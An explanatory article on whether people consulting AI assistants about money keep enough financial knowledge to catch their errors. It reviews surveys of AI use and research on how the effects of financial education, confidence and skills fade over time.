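# Just-in-time AI help and the knowledge people need to check it

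## Getting help at the moment of decision

Just-in-time AI help is help that a person gets from an AI assistant, usually a chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, when they have to make a decision. The older approach is to learn the subject beforehand, at school or at work. In February 2026 Pew Research Center found that about four in ten US adults use chatbots to search for information, and about a quarter use them every day. Assistants make mistakes, and the person who asked is often the only one in a position to catch them. Personal finance is the easiest field in which to study whether people can catch these mistakes and how much they must know first, because researchers have spent decades measuring what people know about money and what effect teaching has.

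### Two funds that track one index

Suppose a saver has $10,000 to put away for 30 years and asks an assistant to choose between two index funds. An index fund buys the shares on a published list, such as the S&P 500 for large US companies, so it earns roughly what those shares earn. Both funds track the same index, but one charges a yearly fee of 0.1% of the money invested and the other charges 1.1%. The assistant recommends the fund that charges 1.1%.

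If the shares return 6% a year before fees, the saver keeps about 5.9% in the cheap fund and 4.9% in the dear one. Over 30 years that comes to:

- cheap fund: 10,000 × 1.059³⁰ ≈ $55,800
- dear fund: 10,000 × 1.049³⁰ ≈ $42,000

The recommendation costs the saver about $13,800, a quarter of what they could have had. The two funds' fees differ by only about $100 in the first year, and a saver who multiplies that by 30 gets $3,000, less than a quarter of the true loss. The loss is larger because the fund charges its percentage every year on the whole balance, which grows, and money paid in fees the first year earns no returns in the other 29.

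To notice the mistake, the saver has to know that two funds tracking the same index hold the same shares, so the fee is almost the only reason to choose one over the other. They also have to think to check the fee, which the assistant may not have mentioned. They can then turn the recommendation down without calculating compound growth, which would only show how much the mistake would have cost.

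Fewer people know that one fact than you might expect. In *Why Does the Law of One Price Fail?*, Choi, Laibson and Madrian (2010) ran an experiment very close to this case. Each participant divided $10,000 among four S&P 500 index funds, with a reward that depended on how the portfolio then performed. Participants overwhelmingly failed to keep fees down. Better service could not explain their choices, because the funds provided them with none. Many gave heavy weight to each fund's average return since it opened, but for funds that hold the same shares, that figure depends largely on the opening date. In one version of the experiment, the researchers made the fees easy to see. Participants then put more money in the cheaper funds, but over 80% still did not put all of it in the cheapest. Seeing the fee was evidently not enough for people who did not know that it should decide their choice.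 Participants with more financial literacy (knowledge of basic financial concepts, usually measured by the share of test questions answered correctly) paid less in fees.

People understand compound interest no better. In *A decade of tracking financial literacy in America*, Yakoboski, Lusardi and colleagues (2026) asked US adults how long a $1,000 debt takes to double at 20% annual interest if the borrower pays nothing, and 40% correctly answered that it takes under five years.

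A real assistant would probably not recommend the expensive fund. For *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) collected questions about spending and investing from about 1,000 US adults, put them to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and simulated the effects of following its answers for life. The model mostly steered people towards diversified share funds and larger savings, and two other models gave similar results. Its advice was weaker in other areas. For example, it recommended sharp spending cuts after a job loss even to people with enough savings to avoid them. The expensive fund is therefore an example of an error that is possible and easy to describe. It is also an easy test for the user, because both fees are visible and one fact settles the question.

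### Three kinds of help

**Education in advance** is teaching that comes months or years before the decisions it is meant to improve. Suppose the saver learned what an index fund is in a personal finance course at seventeen. If they still remember it at forty, the recommendation will look wrong to them as soon as they see the two fees, without a warning from anyone, but the course won't help them if they have forgotten it.

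**Just-in-time education** teaches people shortly before a decision so that they can judge better for themselves. A pension provider might show the saver a five-minute lesson on fund fees on the day they choose a fund. The knowledge is fresh, but it covers only what the lesson's designer anticipated. A lesson on spreading risk across many companies would be accurate but wouldn't help this saver choose, because both funds spread risk equally well.

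**Just-in-time advice** is a recommendation or answer that a person gets at the moment of decision and can follow without learning anything. When the advice is right, it may well be the best of the three for the time it takes, since the saver spends a minute and ends up with $55,800. But if it is wrong, the saver can check it only against what they already knew.

A chatbot can teach or advise, and people use it for both. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in the UK, commissioned a survey of 5,026 consumers in April 2026. According to the FCA's *AI Consumer Research*, 72% of those who used AI for their finances had it summarise, explain or simplify information, and 61% had it suggest what they should do. Taha Choukhmane, the MIT economist behind the simulation, recommends using AI to learn. In *20% of Americans are already using AI for financial advice*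 (Morga, 2026), he encourages people to have it "explain and define" terms such as mutual fund and index fund.

It is sensible to ask an assistant to explain a subject when making a decision, but an explanation from the assistant that gave the recommendation is not an independent check on it. An assistant that favours a more expensive fund may say that the higher fee pays for better management, and a saver who learns about fees from that explanation will learn the same error.

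People's knowledge also affects the answer they get. Choukhmane and colleagues found that the model recommended a smaller share in equities when the person asking had lower financial literacy. In the simulation, following the advice given to the more literate group led to about 5% more wealth at age 60.

### Everyday oversight

Everyday oversight is an ordinary user's ability to notice, check and reject a wrong answer from an AI assistant. The saver notices when the 1.1% seems odd, checks by looking up what each fund holds, and rejects the answer by buying the other fund. People can manage one step but fail at the next. Choi and colleagues report that participants who chose high-fee funds did so despite sensing they were making a mistake.

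Professionals and developers work under different conditions from the saver. A developer can put thousands of questions to a model, count the errors and change the model, and mostly cares how often it goes wrong, while the saver needs to know whether a single answer is right. Inside a UK financial firm, rules make named senior managers accountable, and staff already have procedures for testing the models they rely on. In *The Mills Review*, a study of AI in consumer finance for the FCA, Mills (2026) expects firms to extend those procedures to AI. Mills also expects that consumers will have to oversee, understand and challenge AI-driven decisions, but they have no staff to test the models for them.

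They also have little protection if they miss an error. Someone in the UK who loses money on investment advice from a general-purpose chatbot has no formal route to redress. Only 40% of consumers in the FCA survey knew this, and 41% of people who already used AI for their finances wrongly believed they had some protection.

A trained person can use the same tool very differently. Michigan Public's *AI chatbots are offering financial advice. Should you trust them?* describes how Danielle Harrison, a financial planner in Missouri, told an AI model that her husband was joining her firm and asked how to structure the business. The model answered confidently that she needed an S corporation, a form with some tax advantages. Harrison kept adding facts until it recommended a limited liability company instead. She said she knew which facts to add because of her background knowledge. This is one planner's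 anecdote, but someone new to the subject could hardly attempt this kind of checking.

People may also never find out that the advice they took was bad. Pawan Jain, a finance professor writing in Live Science's *AI is giving people bad money advice*, calls financial advice a credence good, economists' term for something whose quality the buyer often cannot judge even after buying it. Jain gives the example of a retired woman of 63 who asks a chatbot when to claim her state pension. The answer is fluent but overlooks her husband's age and poor health, which could reverse the advice, and she may never learn that it did. The choice between the two funds is also hard to judge afterwards. After 30 years, the saver in the more expensive fund has more than four times what they put in, and the fund's statements won't show the missing $13,800. A professional who compares many clients' accounts might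 notice the pattern, but the saver has only one account and would have to go looking for it.

Jain goes further and argues that obvious errors are fairly safe because they lead people to consult a human adviser, while confidently stated errors keep them from doing so. This is plausible, but Jain offers little direct evidence. The article's figures on losses come from a company's own poll.

### How many people ask, and how many act

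Estimates of how many people ask AI about money range from about one in eight to nearly half. The most reliable US figures come from two surveys that used probability panels, which recruit members at random instead of accepting volunteers. In one of them, Yakoboski and colleagues surveyed 3,602 adults in January 2026 and found that 19% had ever asked an AI tool about personal finance. Over the previous year, 4% had used AI at least monthly to manage their money or inform a decision, and another 9% had done so occasionally.

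In *Where Americans and Canadians Turn for Financial Guidance*, Kemp reports Gallup's finding that 18% of Americans who sought financial guidance in the past year used AI for it. Three-quarters of adults sought guidance, so about 13 or 14% of all adults used AI this way, almost the same as the 13% in the January survey. Gallup surveyed 5,075 people aged 21 and over in March and April 2026, according to Morga.

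Other polls have found much higher use. The data company J.D. Power found that 40% of 4,000 people had used AI to help manage their finances within a three-month period, Michigan Public reported. Of the online sample that Choukhmane and colleagues recruited, 48% said they had sought financial advice or information from AI over a similar period. People who sign up to answer surveys online are probably more willing than most to try a chatbot, so the lower figures deserve more weight. In the UK, the FCA survey, which set quotas to match the population, put current use at 16%.

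Fewer people act on what they read. Verasight's *Three-quarters of Americans haven't used AI to manage money or investments*, a March 2026 survey of 1,000 US adults, found that 9% had relied on something AI told them when deciding how to save, budget or spend, and 5% had made a specific investment on that basis. Among British people who had used AI while shopping for a financial product, between 14% and 25%, depending on the product, told the FCA that they followed its suggestion. For investments, 18% said they followed it and 78% said they compared it with other information.

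This is less reassuring than it sounds, because these are people's own accounts of what they did, and people can compare sources without catching an error. A saver who reads the expensive fund's brochure has consulted a second source but is no better off. Respondents could also tick several answers, so some may have compared sources, found nothing wrong and gone ahead.

General wariness about AI's financial advice is widespread. Kemp reports that only 3% of US adults have a great deal of confidence in AI's financial expertise. In July 2026 the FCA surveyed 666 people aged 18 to 40 who owned investments or were considering them. Its *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities* reports that 73% knew AI can give inaccurate information and 86% understood that they should check its sources, but 38% thought it fine to invest based on AI's output alone. A saver who knows that assistants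 sometimes make mistakes may still not know whether one has made a mistake about a particular pair of funds.

The typical user knows something about money. Yakoboski and colleagues found that 26% of adults with very high financial literacy had asked AI about personal finance, compared with 14% of those with very low literacy, and the link held after they adjusted for demographic differences. But Gen Z, the youngest adults in the survey, were more likely to have asked than baby boomers (almost 30% compared with 8%), even though they answered only 38% of the test questions correctly, the lowest score of any generation.

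### Does knowledge fade, and does checking need it?

Mills describes two possible outcomes. People who hand their thinking to AI may become less able to judge whether its output is reliable and less prepared to act if the service fails. But if a reliable agent can pursue their goals safely, they may not need deep financial knowledge at all. Many people share the first worry, with 57% of UK consumers telling the FCA they were highly concerned about losing the ability to make financial decisions unaided.

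Which view is closer to the truth depends on whether knowledge fades when people do not use it, and whether people need that knowledge to check an assistant's answer.

If knowledge fades and people need it to check an assistant's help, a school course cannot protect a saver at forty unless something refreshes that knowledge, and people who ask an assistant every time have less occasion to refresh it. If knowledge fades but a habit of asking for a second opinion works as well for checking, little is lost. If checking needs knowledge that lasts, the old case for teaching people early still stands. The answer may differ from one piece of knowledge to another. "Same index, so take the cheaper fund" is short enough to remember for life, but the rules on pension withdrawals are not.

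The first part has been studied for a long time, and one much-cited source is a 2014 meta-analysis by Fernandes, Lynch and Netemeyer. A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies into one estimate. Experiments that give people wrong AI advice and count how many follow it are more recent. The most informative studies of both kinds are randomised trials, in which researchers decide by lot who gets the teaching or the AI help, so the groups differ at the start only by chance. Because the studies in a meta-analysis use different tests and outcomes, researchers convert each result into an effect size, which is the difference between treated and untreated groups in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely people's results spread. If scores on a 28-question test have an SD of 7 and a course adds 1.4 correct answers on average, its effect size is 0.2 SD.

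## How quickly the effects of financial education fade

Most of what researchers know about how the effects of financial education fade comes from two meta-analyses that disagree. Both cover knowledge, such as whether somebody can still explain on a test how an index fund works, and behaviour, such as what bank records show they did with their money. A person checking an AI assistant's recommendation needs the knowledge, but most of the long-run evidence is about behaviour.

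### One-tenth of one per cent

*Financial Literacy, Financial Education and Downstream Financial Behaviors* (Fernandes, Lynch and Netemeyer, 2013; journal version 2014) pooled 201 studies from 168 papers. In 90 of the studies, people received some teaching, anything from a newsletter to a high-school course, and researchers then looked at whether they saved, planned for retirement, kept out of debt or avoided needless fees. In the other 111, which involved no teaching, researchers tested people's financial literacy and checked whether high scorers also handled money better.

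Fernandes and colleagues used the correlation coefficient r rather than standard deviations. An r of 0 means two things have no linear relation, and an r of 1 means they move in perfect step. The average r between teaching and later behaviour was .032. Teaching therefore explained about 0.1% (.032 squared) of the variance in behaviour, which measures how much people differ from one another. In the 15 randomised trials, r was .009, and its margin of error included zero.

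Test scores predicted behaviour better than courses did, with an r of .134, or 1.8% of the variance. Fernandes and colleagues suspect that much of this link comes from other traits, rather than from knowledge that courses fail to teach. In their survey of 543 US adults, financial literacy predicted all five of the behaviours they asked about, such as having an emergency fund. It predicted only one once they allowed for numeracy, planning ahead with money, confidence in looking up financial information and willingness to take investment risks. Careful planners may both know more and save more, in which case teaching someone the facts won't make them a careful planner.

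The courses also taught people rather little, so there was not much to forget. In 12 papers that measured knowledge as well as behaviour, teaching explained 0.44% of the variance in test scores, an effect of about 0.13 SD. On the imaginary 28-question test, that is less than one extra correct answer.

### How the decay model works

Fernandes and colleagues also proposed that the results were weak because researchers often measured behaviour after the teaching had worn off. To test this, they needed to know how long each course lasted and how much later researchers measured behaviour. Most papers left these details out. Only 33 gave the hours of teaching (9.7 on average) and only 29 gave the delay (11 months on average). They used these data to fit a regression, an equation that predicts a study's r from its hours and its delay.

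Longer courses had larger effects, and longer delays went with smaller ones, though the decline slowed as the months passed. Hours and delay also interacted: the longer the delay, the less an extra hour of teaching was worth. At the average delay of 11 months, an extra hour added .0032 to r. Each further month of delay took .0002 off that figure, and each month less added .0002. For a delay of m months:

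value of an extra hour = .0032 − .0002 × (m − 11)

This works out as follows:

- straight after the course: .0032 + .0022 = .0054
- after 11 months: .0032
- after 20 months: .0032 − .0018 = .0014

Ten extra hours of financial education would add .054 to r immediately but only .014 at 20 months, so about three-quarters of the initial gain fades by then.

On the fitted curves, one hour of teaching has the same predicted effect immediately afterwards as 12 hours have ten months later, and six hours have the same predicted effect immediately afterwards as 18 hours have ten months later. After 18.5 months, even 24 hours of teaching have no statistically significant effect on behaviour. Fernandes and colleagues therefore favour just-in-time education over long courses taught years before the decision.

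The model is weaker evidence than its exact figures suggest. "No significant effect" means that the margin of error includes zero, and that margin is wide at long delays because so few studies measured them. Twenty-nine papers are also very few to estimate four slopes at once. And the programmes that researchers revisited after two years were different from those they revisited after two weeks, so if the later group were worse programmes, or served people with less money to save, that difference would appear as decay in the model.

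### What "variance explained" hides

In *Financial Education Affects Financial Knowledge and Downstream Behaviors*, Kaiser, Lusardi and colleagues (2020) object to the 0.1% figure because, they argue, measuring effects by the variance they explain makes useful ones look minuscule.

People's saving differs mostly because of income, age, family and temperament. A course changes none of these, so even when it helps, it can account for only a very small share of the differences between people. Suppose half of an untaught group has an emergency fund, and a course raises the share to 53% in a taught group of the same size. The correlation between taking the course and having the fund is about .03. Squaring that gives the share of the variance the course explains, which is about 0.1%. Three more people in every hundred with an emergency fund is a modest result, but it could easily be worth a few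 hours of teaching.

Kaiser and colleagues give an example from schooling. The median education programme in developing countries raises learning by about 0.13 SD, equivalent to between 0.6 and 0.9 years of ordinary school by one set of estimates. They calculate that the programme explains 0.36% of the variance.

Kaiser and colleagues are right about the unit, but the effect in the early randomised trials is small in any unit. An r of .009 corresponds to about one more person in a hundred having an emergency fund. Kaiser and colleagues needed more trials to overturn that result.

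### Seventy-six randomised trials

Fernandes and colleagues drew their randomised evidence from 13 papers. By January 2019, Kaiser and colleagues had found 76 randomised experiments with more than 160,000 participants, and they analysed only those. On average, teaching raised financial knowledge by 0.20 SD, or 1.4 extra correct answers on a 28-question test. It improved financial behaviour by 0.10 SD, which is like raising the share of people with an emergency fund from 50% to 55%. That is more than five times the effect on behaviour in Fernandes and colleagues' randomised evidence, where r was .009, or 0.018 SD.

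Part of the increase comes from a difference in method. Fernandes and colleagues assumed that every programme had the same true effect, which gives large studies most of the weight. When Kaiser and colleagues made the same assumption with their larger set of trials, they found an effect of 0.065 SD. They prefer to let the true effect vary, which seems sensible when one programme is a brochure and another is a year of classes.

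The average may still overstate the effect. Kaiser, Lusardi and colleagues' *Appendix to accompany “Financial education affects financial knowledge and downstream behaviors”* reports that the effect on behaviour fell to 0.043 SD after a correction for journals' preference for positive results. In the seven experiments precise enough to reliably detect an effect of 0.1 SD, the average effect was 0.04 SD, still about twice the earlier estimate.

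The appendix also lists mistakes in the older dataset. Fernandes and colleagues had recorded a trial on rainfall insurance in India as showing a negative effect on saving, although it did not measure saving, and they accepted the correction. They had also classed three randomised papers as non-randomised, including the index-fund experiment by Choi, Laibson and Madrian. When Kaiser and colleagues recoded the original trials, they estimated effects of 0.025 to 0.041 SD, depending on the method, and none of the margins of error included zero. The early trials were therefore somewhat more encouraging than the 2014 article suggested, but most of the change in the estimate came from newer trials.

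Kaiser and colleagues looked for decay by grouping the results according to the time between teaching and measurement. The groups overlap, so a result from 30 months after a course counts in every row of this table except the top one.

| Delay | Effect on knowledge (SD) | Trials | Effect on behaviour (SD) | Trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 6 months | 0.23 | 36 | 0.099 | 34 |
| 6 months or more | 0.14 | 15 | 0.071 | 28 |
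| 12 months or more | 0.14 | 5 | 0.088 | 18 |
| 18 months or more | no data | 0 | 0.065 | 10 |
| 24 months or more | no data | 0 | 0.057 | 7 |

The effect on knowledge is about 40% smaller after six months than before, a statistically significant difference. On the 28-question test, the gain drops from 1.6 correct answers to one. For behaviour, the drop at six months is smaller and only marginally significant, and after that the effect goes up and down without a clear trend. The estimate for two years or more has a 95% confidence interval from 0.001 to 0.114 SD, so the true effect could be almost nothing or as large as it was in the first few months.

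Kaiser and colleagues also reran the decay model with 419 estimates from 52 studies, and none of the coefficients was significant. This result neither confirms nor refutes the model. The most important coefficient is the interaction, which measures how much each month of delay reduces the value of an extra hour. In the original model it was −.0002 in units of r, or roughly −.0004 SD. In the rerun it was −.0001 SD with a standard error of .0003, so the plausible range, about −.0007 to +.0005, includes both the original estimate and zero.

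Their own conclusion is about as cautious. They see some decline when effects are measured six months or more after the teaching, but no evidence for or against further decay. The figures by delay come from the 2020 working paper. Kaiser, Lusardi and colleagues (2022) published a version under the same title in the *Journal of Financial Economics*, which also covers 76 experiments and more than 160,000 people. In a summary of that version, *Financial Education Matters* (2022), they repeat that they can neither support nor refute decay.

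### Nine years later in Brazil, seven in Peru

The longest delay in those 76 experiments was under three years, so evidence on longer-run effects has to come from other studies. *The Long-Term Impact of High School Financial Education* (Bruhn, Garber and colleagues, 2022) reports a follow-up to a trial of 892 public high schools and about 25,000 students in Brazil. Half of the schools, chosen at random, had included financial lessons in mathematics, science, history and Portuguese classes over 17 months in 2010 and 2011.

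The results at the time were mixed. Students in the treated schools scored a quarter of a standard deviation higher on a test of financial proficiency, and they were more likely to save and to keep a budget. But they were also more likely to use expensive credit, such as credit cards, and to fall behind on payments. Bruhn and colleagues point out that the textbooks plainly recommended saving and budgeting but gave the pros and cons of credit without advising against it.

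For the follow-up, the researchers matched about 16,000 of the former students to central bank records that ran to February 2020. By then the effect on credit had reversed. Treated students were less likely than the control group to have credit card debt (by 1.4 percentage points, against 23% in the control group), overdrafts (0.9 points, against 11%) and late loan payments (0.9 points, against 15%). This kind of debt is expensive in Brazil, where the largest institutions charged between 170% and 420% a year for it. The differences in card debt and overdrafts were as large eight to nine years after the course as after five to seven. Each of these three differences is about 0.03 standard deviations, roughly a third of the average short-run effect on behaviour in the 76 trials.

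A decay curve cannot describe an effect that changes sign. Bruhn and colleagues suggest that the treated students tried expensive credit early, while the sums were small, and learned to avoid it. If so, some of the later improvement came from experience that the course prompted, and the students may have remembered little of the course itself. The data cannot settle this because the follow-up used only administrative records and did not retest the students' knowledge.

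The course's effects on employment might also explain the credit results. Treated students were 1.2 percentage points less likely to hold a formal job and 0.7 points more likely to own a registered microbusiness, and people without a formal wage may borrow less. Bruhn and colleagues found similar credit effects when they looked only at former students in formal jobs, but the course had influenced who held those jobs, so this check does not fully rule out the explanation. They also could not trace more than half of the original students, though those they did trace were similar across the two groups at the start.

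Two studies in Peru followed up students three and seven years after financial education lessons at school. Frisancho (2020), in *Is School-Based Financial Education Effective?*, found that after three years, treated students were less likely to have a black mark on their credit record for unpaid bills or card statements. Chong Chong, Frisancho and colleagues (2025), in *Lasting Lessons*, examined nearly 60,000 people after seven years. Treated students owed 7.2% more in total than the others, on slightly better terms, and repaid no better or worse. The repayment advantage found at three years therefore did not appear at seven, although the two studies may have measured repayment differently.

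Treated students ended up borrowing less in Brazil and more in Peru. In both countries, they moved away from revolving credit, such as credit cards, which lets a borrower carry a balance from month to month. Perhaps rules as short as "don't carry a balance on a card" or "same index, so take the cheaper fund" outlast the rest of a course, but neither study tested this.

### School requirements in the United States

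American evidence covers people into their thirties, but it comes from changes in state law rather than random assignment. Heubeck (2026) reports in *More States Require Personal Finance. But Does It Actually Work?* that 39 states had passed laws requiring personal finance for high-school graduation by June 2026. Thirteen of them let schools teach the material within another course, such as economics.

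Collins and Urban (2025), in *The Devil Is in the Details*, compared the two arrangements among people aged 22 to 34. The study covered five states that had introduced a standalone course for classes graduating between 2008 and 2019, ten that had introduced an embedded requirement, and 14 that had neither. In each state with a rule, they compared people who left school before the rule with those who left after it, and they used the states without a rule to account for changes that were happening anyway.

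A standalone requirement raised credit scores by about two points, or 0.3% of the average score. Most of the gain seems to have come from people with low scores, and the share of people with poor ("subprime") scores fell by 1.2 percentage points. Collins and Urban compare this with an earlier finding that a hospital stay lowers an insured adult's score by 1.6 points a year later. The requirement also raised people's ratings of their own financial well-being by 1.9 points on a scale centred on about 50, a little under half the amount that losing a job lowers them. Embedded requirements had no detectable effect on either measure.

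The simplest explanation for the gap is that many students in the embedded states never had the lessons. Heubeck cites a 2024 study by Carly Urban, an economist who co-wrote both this comparison and the 76-trial meta-analysis. It found that only 39% of students in those states received any instruction in personal finance, so the missing effect there is weak evidence of forgetting. The contrast between the two arrangements is also uncertain, because the credit score estimates for embedded states were too imprecise to differ significantly from those for standalone states, and five states are a small sample for a national conclusion.

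Urban (2023) also lists less favorable findings on mandates. One study found that requirements made no difference to retirement saving, and another found that they lowered financial well-being among people whose education ended with a high-school diploma. Collins and Urban suggest that the lessons may have made this group more realistic about their prospects. In their own data, standalone courses raised financial well-being for this group too.

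Kaiser and colleagues mention an evaluation of older mandates, from 1957 to 1982, that found no effect on investment or on managing credit. Those mandates often amounted to a single lecture by someone from a bank. A null result decades later could mean equally that the effect faded or that one lecture never had an effect.

None of these results directly measures how quickly the effects fade. Collins and Urban's main figures are averages over ages 22 to 34, so a large effect that disappeared by age 30 could produce the same average as a small one that lasted. But the results make it unlikely that a semester-long course generally stops having an effect after 18.5 months, because even the youngest people in the comparison were about four years out of school.

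### How much is left, and of what

The best available estimate is that knowledge gains from financial education shrink by about two-fifths when the test comes more than six months after the teaching. Five trials tested knowledge after a year or more, but none tested it beyond 18 months, so the longer-term effect is unknown. A saver who took a personal finance course at seventeen may ask an AI assistant about index funds at forty, a gap of 23 years and much longer than any trial covered.

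Even the drop at six months may reflect untaught people catching up rather than taught people forgetting. An effect is the gap between the two groups, so it shrinks in either case. Someone who never had the course may learn what a fund fee is when they join a pension plan. That would be good news for everyday oversight, since more people could then spot the expensive fund. Meta-analyses of gaps can't show which happened. To find out, researchers would have to report how the taught group's own scores changed over time.

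Effects on behaviour seem to fade more slowly, from about 0.10 SD in the first six months to perhaps 0.06 SD after two years, with a wide margin of error. In Brazil, small effects remained after nine years. Fernandes and colleagues claimed in their abstract that even long courses have no effect after 20 months. That was a reasonable reading of 29 papers in 2013, but it is too strong now. Their more modest claim, that recent lessons tend to have a larger effect than old ones, is still plausible.

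Lasting behaviour is poor evidence of lasting knowledge, though. A Brazilian who got into trouble with a credit card at eighteen can avoid card debt for life without being able to explain how the interest builds up. With that habit they can avoid repeating the mistake, but it won't help them judge an assistant's answer about something they have never done, such as choosing between two funds. If they have forgotten what they learned but still feel confident, they may not think to check the answer.

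## What fades first: facts, skills or confidence

How well people can oversee an assistant depends partly on whether their confidence fades along with their knowledge. A saver who realises they have forgotten how fund fees work can look it up before following the assistant's advice.

### A course that raised confidence but not test scores

Stephen Atlas, Nilton Porto, Jing Jian Xiao and Michael Weir of the University of Rhode Island ran a randomised trial with 256 final-year college students. Half the students worked through five online modules on credit, budgeting, student loans, employee benefits, and saving and investing. The modules combined reading with quizzes and took about 2.5 hours in total, with no teacher or grade. The fullest account of the results is *Online Financial Information for College Students* (2020), a short summary from the National Endowment for Financial Education,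 which paid for the trial.

Students who had taken the modules did no better than the others on knowledge questions from outside sources. They did improve on the modules' own quizzes, but the control group never took those, so the two groups can't be compared on them. Both groups were equally confident immediately after the modules, but the students who had taken them were more confident at one week, three months and six months. At six months, around graduation, confidence fell in both groups, but it fell less among those who had taken the modules. By twelve months it had recovered in both groups and the difference was gone.

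Atlas, Porto and colleagues had given a different account in an abstract for a 2019 conference, based on six months of follow-up.

| | 2019 abstract | 2020 summary |
|---|---|---|
| Follow-up | 6 months | 12 months |
| Knowledge | Faded sooner than confidence | No gain on outside questions |
| Confidence | Outlasted knowledge | Higher from one week to six months, no difference at twelve |
| Behaviour | Good intentions faded sooner than confidence | Better money management for about a week |

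The abstract implies that the students learned something and then forgot it while still feeling that they knew it. According to the foundation, they never learned anything that helped with a new question, so they had no such knowledge to forget. Both accounts could be true if the abstract refers to the modules' own quizzes, but it doesn't specify the test. A full paper would probably settle the matter, but the foundation's project page, *Understanding Financial Literacy Decay to Improve Financial Behaviors of Young Adults*, lists the research as unpublished, and no journal version seems to exist.

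The confidence result is also less certain than it looks. The foundation called a difference significant if the two groups' error bars, each extending one standard error either side of the average, did not touch. For groups of similar size and spread, the bars separate once the averages differ by 2 of those standard errors. The standard error of the difference is √2 times as large, so a difference counted as significant at only 2/√2 ≈ 1.4 of its own standard errors. Chance alone produces a gap at least that big about 16% of the time, while the usual limit for significance is 5%. Three gaps in the same direction are more convincing than one, but these are not independent because they came from the same students.

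The National Endowment for Financial Education's *Recalling Confidence for Better Outcomes* (2020) describes a separate experiment in which the same team found a similar pattern among 491 people aged 18 to 25. Those who watched a six-minute video on emergency savings felt more confident than those who watched an unrelated video, but scored no better on knowledge.

Confidence can fade quickly too. In *Increasing financial confidence in Canadian women*, Peetz, Howard and colleagues (2026) had young women define financial terms, share stories of good financial decisions, or do both. Immediately afterwards, all three groups were more confident than a control group, by up to 0.23 points on a five-point scale. After a month, the largest gap was 0.13 points, and the other two were no longer statistically significant. It is too early to say that confidence generally outlasts knowledge. There is better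 evidence that a short lesson can raise confidence without a measurable gain in knowledge.

### Why a checker needs accurate confidence

People usually check an answer because something about it looks wrong or because they doubt their own grasp of the subject. A saver who doesn't know to choose between two index funds by their fees won't see anything wrong with a 1.1% fee. If they also feel they understand funds, they have no reason to look further, whereas a saver who feels ignorant might at least ask someone.

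Low confidence causes trouble when the saver needs to reject an answer. They have to trust their own judgement over a fluent explanation, and many people who know the relevant fact may not. The 1,119 women in the Canadian study underestimated their scores on a financial literacy test by about a fifth. Raising or lowering everyone's confidence would not solve the problem, because people need to be sure of what they know and still doubt the rest.

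Most people's confidence is a poor guide to their knowledge. Peetz and colleagues found a correlation of only .15 between financial confidence and test scores. If both follow a bell curve, about 55% of the more confident half would also be in the more knowledgeable half, compared with 50% by chance. Kang (2022), in *Making it Stick*, reports a similar mismatch among 175 college students who had attended a workshop on credit. About five months after their last contact with the material, students who had taken practice quizzes one week and four weeks after the workshop answered 61% of questions correctly. Students who had done all their quizzes within two days answered 49% correctly, and those with no quizzes 54%. All three groups rated their confidence at about 6 out of 10 despite these differences. Kang had no scores from before the workshop, so some of the gap in knowledge may have existed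 already.

Looking things up can also raise confidence. Peetz and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which 521 people either searched Google for the answers to questions such as "What is a Bear Market?" or received the answers without searching. The searchers became more confident that they could recognise a good investment, though knowing what a bear market is (a long fall in share prices) hardly helps anyone recognise one. Asking a chatbot to explain a term might have the same effect, but the experiment did not test chatbots.

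### Spanish after fifty years

Psychologists have measured what people still know decades after a course, though in other school subjects, most famously Spanish. In *Semantic memory content in permastore*, Bahrick (1984) tested 733 people who had studied Spanish at school up to 50 years earlier. They took reading, vocabulary and grammar tests, and reported how much Spanish they had taken, their grades and how often they had used the language since, which for most was hardly ever.

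Former Spanish students' knowledge of the language declined steeply for the first three to six years, then stayed about the same for up to 30 years before a final decline in old age. Bahrick called the knowledge that lasted the "permastore". By his estimate, people forgot individual items either within six years or after more than 25, and almost never in between. People who had taken more Spanish and earned better grades kept more of it.

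This is encouraging for education in advance, because if financial knowledge behaves the same way, the saver at forty remembers about as much from their course as they did at twenty-three. But Bahrick compared different people at different times since school, and their grades and course records are only a rough measure of what each person originally knew. Spanish students also meet the same common words hundreds of times over several years, while a personal finance course may cover index funds in a single lesson, which may leave nothing in the permastore.

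A trial in Uganda suggests that short financial courses can leave very little lasting knowledge. Karlan, Horn and colleagues (2023), in *Does lasting behavior change require knowledge change*, randomly assigned 240 youth clubs to receive financial education, access to savings accounts, both or neither. Members who received the education knew more after one year, but after five years that advantage had essentially disappeared. Their savings and income were still higher than the control group's, as were the savings and income of members who received only the accounts. The accounts alone had not raised financial knowledge even at one year.

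### Ideas and formulas

Some parts of a lesson last longer than others. In *Evaluating the Effects of a Low-Cost, Online Financial Education Program*, Clark, Lin and colleagues (2024) gave Americans over 45 one roughly two-minute story about compound interest, inflation or spreading risk, while a control group read nothing. In all, 2,271 people answered questions before, immediately after and eight months later.

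The story about risk followed a couple who learned not to put all their savings into one company. It raised the share of correct answers on its two questions by 18.7 and 17.8 percentage points compared with the control group. Eight months later, the gains were 8.5 and 7.8 points, a little under half the original effect.

The compound interest story taught the Rule of 72, which estimates how many years money takes to double by dividing 72 by the interest rate. At 6%, it takes about 12 years. Readers did 16.6 points better on a question that required this calculation, but after eight months the gain was no longer statistically significant. Clark and colleagues suggest that the rule was harder to remember than the danger of putting all one's eggs in one basket.

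This is the closest available test of whether people remember a financial idea better than a calculation, but the two stories also covered different topics, and readers may have found investing more interesting. Readers also won't necessarily remember an idea just because it is simple. The compound interest story included the easy idea that it pays to start saving early, but scores on the question about it did not improve significantly, even immediately after reading.

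### Skills that people stop practising

Checking an answer also takes skills, such as comparing two products or estimating a cost. The best-known review of how skills fade is a 1998 meta-analysis by Winfred Arthur and colleagues, which drew 189 results from 53 articles in which people learned a task, stopped practising and then took another test. *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Tatel, 2023) describes the review in detail.

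The effect sizes measure how much people's performance changed from its level at the end of training, so they aren't comparable with the 0.20 SD that financial courses add to knowledge. People tested within a day had lost almost nothing, while those tested after more than a year had lost about 1.4 SD. The correlation between time since training and the size of the loss was about .5. Performance fell by 1.15 SD on cognitive tasks, such as solving problems, and by 0.75 SD on physical tasks.

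Arthur and colleagues had little evidence about long gaps, though. Half of their results came from gaps of a week or less, and only about 2% from gaps of more than a year. The cognitive tasks also included memorising nonsense syllables, which have no meaning, so they are a poor guide to how long someone remembers what a fee is. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, a later meta-analysis restricted to training relevant to workplaces, found an average loss of only 0.38 SD and no clear linear relation between the loss and the length of the gap.

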